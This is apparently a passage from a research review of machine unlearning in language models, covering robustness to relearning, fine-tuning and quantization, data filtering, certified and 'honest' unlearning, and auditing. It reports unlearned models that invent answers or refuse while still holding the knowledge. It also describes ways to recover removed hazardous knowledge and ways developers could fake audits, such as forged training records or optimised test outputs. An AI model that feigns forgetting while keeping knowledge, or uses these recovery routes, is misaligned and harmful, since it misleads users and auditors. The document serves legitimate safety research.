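A model with a single weight shows why this favours flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Close to a minimum, moving the weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}k\delta^2$, where $k$ is the curvature. A change of 0.1 therefore raises the forget loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

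Suppose the sharp minimum has a forget loss of 0.1 and the flat one 0.2. Ordinary unlearning selects the sharp one because its loss is lower. The min-max objective selects the flat one because its worst-case loss is 0.205, compared with 0.6 for the sharp one. To raise the loss by 0.5 at the flat minimum, an attacker would have to move the weight by 1 instead of 0.1. Cutting the curvature by a factor of 100 therefore increases the distance the attacker must move the weight by only a factor of ten.

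The slides show a sharp forget loss after NPO and a smoother one after SAM. They also list other ways to smooth it, such as averaging the loss over random changes to the weights or penalizing steep slopes. Liu reports that all of them made unlearning more robust to relearning, and that smoothing also helped against jailbreaks.

The formula covers only changes no larger than $\rho$, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep training it for as long as they can afford to. The formula also has no term for whether the knowledge is gone, so weights that still encode the knowledge would satisfy it if every small change left the knowledge suppressed. The method may therefore make the knowledge harder to recover without removing it, like rubbish hidden where the dog in Liu's story has more trouble finding it.

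Another ICML 2025 paper from the group, by Changsheng Wang, Yihua Zhang and others, addresses the unintended return of unlearned knowledge. Companies often train a finished model further for a harmless purpose, which can bring that knowledge back. The paper borrows from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a technique that looks for one solution that works in several settings at once. In the version that Liu's group later benchmarked, the additional setting is GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Including these problems during unlearning is meant to make its effects harder to undo through later training on unrelated tasks.

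### How well unlearning survives further training

Fan and colleagues included both designs in their comparison of twelve methods. They trained each unlearned model further, either on the forget set or on one of three unrelated tasks: solving GSM8K's maths problems, judging whether a film review is positive, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. NPO with SAM and NPO with IRM both withstood this training better than NPO alone. So did TAR, which adds a defence against tampering to the RMU approach, although it lost much of RMU's ability to answer open questions. A fourth robust design, RMU with latent adversarial training, showed no consistent improvement over RMU. For the IRM version, the film reviews and sentence pairs are fairer tests than GSM8K, which it had already used during unlearning.

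Among the plain methods, NPO and related methods were generally more robust to training on the forget set, while RMU tended to be more robust to unrelated training. Fan and colleagues then compared NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how much hazardous knowledge each model displayed on WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Lower scores are better, and guessing would score about 0.25.

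| Stage of the test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After further training on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After training on maths problems | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After training on sentence pairs | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After training on film reviews | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The scores after training on the forget set are the hardest to interpret. Feng and colleagues' objection applies to them, because the forget set is biosecurity text and may have retaught the model some of the answers. The results for NPO after training on unrelated text are more damaging. A model doesn't learn biosecurity from film reviews, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. Training on sentence pairs brought back as much of it as training on the biosecurity text did, so a company could restore the knowledge by accident while training the model for an unrelated task.

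The RMU model's results barely changed after unrelated training, which is encouraging. RMU also harmed the model far less than NPO did. Straight after unlearning, the RMU model still scored 0.90 on maths problems, while the NPO model scored zero.

Methods that resisted relearning usually resisted jailbreaks as well. Fan and colleagues suggest that models unlearned with NPO and related methods resist jailbreaks because they have lost some of their ability to generate text, so a jailbreak can draw less out of them. A method can also apparently do well against attacks and still leave the knowledge in the weights. TAR was among the more robust methods in this benchmark, yet 新智元 lists it with NPO among the methods that Shone and Dunlap found suppressing answers just before the output. The two studies used different subjects, biology and cybersecurity, so they don't contradict each other.

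### Compression

Compression can also undo unlearning by accident. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often round its weights, a step called quantization. In 4-bit quantization, each stored weight can take only 16 values. Rounding can cancel a small edit. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both versions round to 0.5.

Fan and colleagues compressed models that had unlearned either the MUSE books or WMDP's hazardous knowledge. Eight-bit compression had little effect on the forgetting scores. The table compares full precision with 4-bit compression. The MUSE scores measure how much book content the model can still recall, and the last row shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

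| Measure | NPO, full | NPO, 4-bit | RMU, full | RMU, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, content to forget | 2.10 | 30.30 | 24.44 | 8.16 |
| MUSE, content to keep | 55.31 | 48.79 | 59.55 | 25.84 |
| WMDP accuracy | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| General knowledge (WMDP models) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

On MUSE, compression undid much of NPO's forgetting. The RMU model seems to have forgotten more after compression, but it also lost more than half its score on the content it was meant to keep, so it had simply become worse. On WMDP, compression changed very little for either method.

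The WMDP result is encouraging for Liu's safety uses of unlearning, though it covers only compression. It also complicates a finding by Deeb and Roger, who suggest that tests may overestimate robustness when researchers first plant the knowledge through extra training, as MUSE does. Under compression, unlearning held up less well for MUSE's planted book content than for the WMDP knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

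A developer can try to filter dangerous documents out of the training data so that a model never learns hazardous knowledge and has none hidden in it. Researchers have tested this by training models from scratch with weaker and stronger filters for material on biological threats. They then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training, and the filtered models proved resistant. That is a much harsher test than the brief relearning in Liu's examples, so filtering looks like the stronger defence for open-weight models.

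Filtering before training gives roughly the same result as exact unlearning afterwards, but it is inflexible because the developer has to know in advance what to leave out. It cannot help with a model that people have already downloaded, or with a person who asks for deletion a year after training. Like unlearning, it has the problem of scope and cannot stop a user from pasting the missing material into a prompt. A developer who wanted to keep the knowledge available for defensive research would have to train a second model.

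Anthropic, working with the company AE Studio, has tried to avoid that drawback with a method called GRAM. It adds neurons to every layer and divides them into groups, one for each category of dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. When the model trains on text from one of those categories, only the matching group changes. The developer can later remove that group for most users and keep it for approved ones. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

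For a new open-weight model and a hazard the developer can name in advance, filtering is probably the better choice on this evidence. Unlearning remains useful for whatever the filter missed and for targets nobody foresaw. Filtering also gives researchers who study unlearning a comparison that WMDP lacks. They can unlearn the hazardous material from an otherwise identical unfiltered model and see how close the result comes to the filtered model, which never had it.

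## How unlearning could be checked and regulated

An auditor could compare a filtered model with an unlearned one, but few developers train both. Usually only the developer knows what went into a model and what the unlearning procedure did to it. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) warns that the honesty of companies offering unlearning "often remains questionable". Even an honest company may be unable to tell whether its procedure worked.

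### Why a claim of unlearning is hard to confirm

Without a retrained model for comparison, it is unclear how an unlearned model should answer. A model that never read a particular news article can still guess some of its contents, so an unlearned model shouldn't necessarily score zero on questions about it. Liu and colleagues mention the workaround of estimating the retrained model's score from similar material that the original model never saw. An auditor might use an article on the same subject published after training ended. If the original model answers 15 percent of the questions about the new article correctly, the unlearned model should score about 15 percent on the old one. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the two articles are, and it is hard to imagine a suitable match for a subject as broad as biosecurity.

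Another approach is membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in the training data. The simplest tests measure how much probability a model gives to the item's text, because models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on. If a test detected someone's records before unlearning but not afterwards, that would be some evidence of removal. However, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even the best tests are poor at distinguishing a large language model's training data from other text. If a test can't detect the records in the original model, failing to detect them in the unlearned one would not be evidence of removal. Membership tests are also of little use when the target is a capability, since the forget set may consist of synthetic text that was never in the training data.

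A developer could instead show an auditor its training records, which list the batch of examples used at each step and the weights that resulted. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could forge these records by replacing some batches with others that produce nearly the same weights. Each step depends on the whole batch's combined effect, so a batch without the disputed document may change the weights in almost the same way as the batch that contained it. The developer could then claim that its model never trained on the document, without changing the model. Liu and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that forged records produce different errors from real training, which may allow auditors to detect the forgery.

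### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning comes with a mathematical proof that the result is statistically close to retraining without the unwanted data. The usual definition borrows from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ a model retrained on the remaining data. Both vary by chance. The procedure is certified if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

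$$\Pr[U \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee, and setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, so that $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If retraining produces a certain kind of model 10 percent of the time, unlearning must produce that kind between about 9 and 11 percent of the time. No test could then reliably tell the two procedures apart, though an auditor would still have to confirm that the developer really ran the certified one.

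Liu and colleagues say such guarantees are generally limited to smaller models of other kinds and require training from scratch, so a developer cannot simply add one to a finished chatbot. They call certified unlearning for large language models an open research question. Even if researchers solved it, a certificate would cover only the influence of named training data, so it could not show that a model had lost a dangerous capability.

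For now, developers have to rely on tests. At the July 2025 meeting that Gray and Smith describe, one expert pointed out that a test can only estimate how likely a system is to behave as intended. The right test depends on the purpose. A test of whether a model has stopped reciting a novel should look for recited passages, whereas a privacy test should look for facts about a person in any wording.

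### Multiple-choice and free answers

Most tests of whether a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge use WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues also had models answer in their own words, and a separate language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. To avoid mistaking bad formatting for forgetting, they put two examples of a concise answer in the prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers in each format.

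| Method | Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3-8B, free answers | Qwen2.5-14B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-14B, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% | 2% | 36% | 28% |
| RMU | 27% | 16% | 32% | 34% |

On Llama, NPO and RMU look equally good on multiple-choice questions, where both reduce the model's scores to near guessing. Before unlearning, 70 percent of the model's free-form answers were correct. NPO reduced this to 2 percent and RMU to 16 percent, and two other automated judges gave similar results.

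NPO's low figure partly reflects broken text. When asked one of the WMDP questions, the NPO model kept repeating the string "@nate". Fan and colleagues examined the scores that the models gave to possible next words and found that NPO had pushed all four answer letters down to similarly low levels, while fragments of malformed text scored highest. RMU had changed the order of the four letters but left the scores closer to the original model's. RMU's reply to the same question, "it is not the way it is added by someone", was meaningless but used ordinary words.

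A model that can't write a sentence will fail a biosecurity question whether or not it still has the knowledge, so the 2 percent doesn't show how much knowledge was removed. NPO's large lead also doesn't carry over to Qwen, where 28 percent of its free answers were correct, compared with 34 percent of RMU's.

Free-form answers can also make unlearning look better than it is. A method called IDK+AP trains a model to say "I don't know" to forget-set questions while still answering others. After this training, only 7 percent of Llama's free-form answers were correct. But methods that train refusals were generally less effective than the others when tested with multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned to decline a question may still pick the right answer from a list.

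*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) checked how well such tests work by applying them to 30 small models trained on facts about TOFU's invented authors and 30 trained on similar material without those facts. A common measure, which counts how many words an answer shares with the correct one, gave the higher score to the model with the knowledge in about 79 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A similar check would be much harder for WMDP's hazardous knowledge.

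### Honest unlearning

In the December 2025 slides, Liu lists the "honesty" of unlearning as an open problem and asks whether an unlearned model truly forgets. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which Liu co-authored, defines honest unlearning. An honestly unlearned model stays as useful and honest as before on the knowledge it should keep. It no longer has the knowledge in the forget set, says it doesn't know when asked, and keeps saying so when the question is repeated or rephrased. "Honest" here describes whether the model's replies match what it knows, and implies nothing about intent.

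By this definition, inventing an answer is dishonest. When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, the RMU model made up a description of the drug. Replacing a forgotten fact with a plausible false one also counts as dishonest, which rules out substituting "Skyball" for "Quidditch", as in the well-known Harry Potter experiment.

A model can also say "I don't know" when it does know the answer. Gu and colleagues found that IDK+AP made a model refuse many questions in conversation, but it still scored highly on the multiple-choice versions. They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, and models trained with NPO and similar methods chose it often. These models still often chose the fifth option when it was changed to "I like the weather in California". After the researchers shuffled the options, the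 NPO model chose "I don't know" 19 percent of the time and the weather remark 18 percent. This is roughly what guessing would give, so the model had apparently favoured the last position regardless of what the option said.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, is a small change to RMU. They recorded an RMU model's internal representation while it refused 20 questions. They then trained the model to produce a similar representation for forget-set text, instead of the random one RMU uses. This took about six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

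Each time a model refused, they asked a follow-up question to test the refusal. The last column gives the share of first refusals that models maintained after the follow-up. Like RMU, the BLUR method disrupts the model's internal representations.

| Method | Refused in first round | Refused in both rounds | First refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
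| RMU + "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR + ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

Adding "I don't know" training to RMU produced slightly more first refusals than adding ReVa, but most of them did not last past one follow-up question. ReVa's refusals were much more stable, which for users is an improvement over RMU's invented answers.

But a stable refusal does not show that the knowledge is gone. ReVa trains the model to refuse, and a model could learn to do so with its knowledge intact. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that stable refusal is necessary but not sufficient, yet they also cite ReVa's refusal rate as a sign of "strong forgetting capability", which assumes that a model that refuses has forgotten. The RMU model with ReVa often declined to answer in conversation, but it chose "I don't know" on only 7 percent of the multiple-choice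 questions, slightly less often than with RMU alone.

A more direct check is to remove the internal direction that controls refusals and measure whether biology scores rise. In the forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, this and other internal probes restored part of the lost accuracy in RMU, NPO and IDK+AP models. The post does not test them on ReVa, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether ReVa survives relearning. They tested it only on WMDP's biology questions and on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how ReVa would work on larger models or other subjects.

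### Traces that unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning may be easier to detect than to verify. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), including Liu, trained a simple classifier to distinguish original models from unlearned ones by either their replies or their internal representations. They report accuracy above 90 percent even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten subject.

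That figure does not apply to every case. Wizwand's benchmark page *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists the paper's detection accuracy for RMU on unrelated general-knowledge questions as 95.8 percent for Yi-34B, 78.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, 76.9 for Qwen2.5-14B and 53.7 for Zephyr-7B. Guessing would give 50 percent. The largest model was the easiest to detect, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly above the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, so size does not explain all the differences. According to a summary of the paper, PaperNotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the low Zephyr result comes from using text alone, and detection from internal representations is nearly perfect. Anyone with the weights of a small RMU model can therefore probably detect the unlearning, even if it may not be noticeable in chat.

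An auditor could use such traces to catch a company that had done nothing. The traces could not show that the unlearning worked, because a model that merely suppresses its knowledge has also changed. Exact unlearning produces an ordinary model trained on less data, with no sign of editing. The closer an approximate method comes to exact unlearning, the fewer traces it leaves to detect.

The same traces can help someone discover what the developer removed. Liu writes in the slides that people can "easily infer or reverse engineer what was unlearned", while the paper's abstract describes this only as a risk. On their conference poster, Chen and colleagues report that a model's outputs can reveal whether particular data belonged to the forget set. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) identified forget-set examples with up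 to 99 percent accuracy in tests on 258 models.

These tests check candidate text that the attacker already has, so they do not by themselves reconstruct unknown text. They could still harm privacy, because confirming that a medical record was in the forget set would reveal that the company had trained on it and probably that someone had asked for its removal. The risk seems smaller for hazardous knowledge, since a developer that announces it has removed biosecurity material has already revealed the subject.

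Comparing the models from before and after unlearning gives an auditor better evidence, and it works even for exact unlearning. However, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts the removed data when both versions are exposed, even if the developer retrained from scratch. One compromise is to let a trusted auditor examine both versions in confidence and give the public only the new one. That could work for a hosted chatbot, but not for an open-weight model whose earlier version people have already downloaded.

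### Proposed rules and new auditing methods

Liu and colleagues discuss regulation in one paragraph near the end of the 2024 paper. They want rules on data retention, consent and the right to be forgotten, and say that regulation must address verification throughout the unlearning process. They consider this especially important in healthcare and security. They do not say who should carry out the checks, what tests a model would have to pass, or what should happen if it fails.

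Their most concrete proposal is an "LLM Unlearning Algorithm Card" that would name the parties involved, describe the data to be unlearned, explain how the developer carried out the unlearning, and include evaluation reports. Fan and colleagues have since recommended that developers also consider whether a removal request is legitimate, report damage to the model's other abilities, test whether the unlearning survives realistic later changes, and keep records that others can audit. They also warn that a robust method could be misused to suppress legitimate information.

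A card would make selective reporting harder, because a developer that listed only multiple-choice scores, for example, would leave an obvious gap. But the developer would still write the card, and its evaluation reports could rely on outputs that the developer controls. Zhou, Zhu and Rongke Liu (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* by making image classifiers pass output-based tests about 97 percent of the time without removing what the classifiers had learned internally. They propose that auditors compare internal representations before and after unlearning, both for the forgotten items and for similar items that the model should keep. This method was correct in about 95 to 99 percent of cases and caught nearly all of the deceptions.

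Their method assumes that the auditor sees the true internal workings of the model the company submitted, and it does not check whether the company deploys that same model. It also tests for change, so RMU, which alters a language model's representations by design, might well pass even if the knowledge were recoverable.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) state in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that a large internal change does not prove removal. Their method measures how sensitive a language model's predictions are to small changes in its weights, before and after unlearning. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted this measure by 7.05 percent on hazardous text, 6.04 percent on harmless text from the same fields, and 0.24 percent on general text. The small shift on general text suggests a well-aimed edit, but the margins of error for the hazardous and harmless text overlap. Three other unlearning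 methods barely changed the measure. An audit like this can expose an unsupported claim of unlearning or damage to neighbouring subjects, and its results would be useful on an algorithm card.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) address the conflict between evidence and secrecy in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. They have the company calculate how much less likely each answer has become since unlearning, and check whether the drop is clearly larger for the forget set than for the retain set. They also test forgetting, retained ability and whether outsiders can detect the forgotten items. None of eleven methods passed all four tests on TOFU. NPO failed only the test of retained ability, while RMU failed both that test and the detection test.

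Their solution is less reassuring because, where the difference is too small, they train the model to widen it, which optimises the number that is supposed to be evidence. Then, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts a reply, and the system rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. This improves the scores but keeps the original model in service with all its knowledge, which is suppression by Liu's standard.

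To run any of the three auditing methods, an auditor or the company must have both the original model and the material to be forgotten. This conflicts with the purpose of a deletion request, because the company would have to keep a person's data, and a model trained on it, to prove that the data was gone. Data retention rules would have to specify who may hold these materials and for how long, which Liu and colleagues leave open.

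No regulator seems to have publicly accepted approximate unlearning as compliance with a deletion duty. Data protection regulators from around the world were invited to the July 2025 meeting, but Gray and Smith's summary mentions no such decision. The summary also leaves open whether personal information "exists within a model" in the legal sense. If a regulator decided that it does not, a company might comply by deleting its stored records and filtering the model's outputs. If the regulator decided that it does, it would also have to decide what evidence of removal is good enough.
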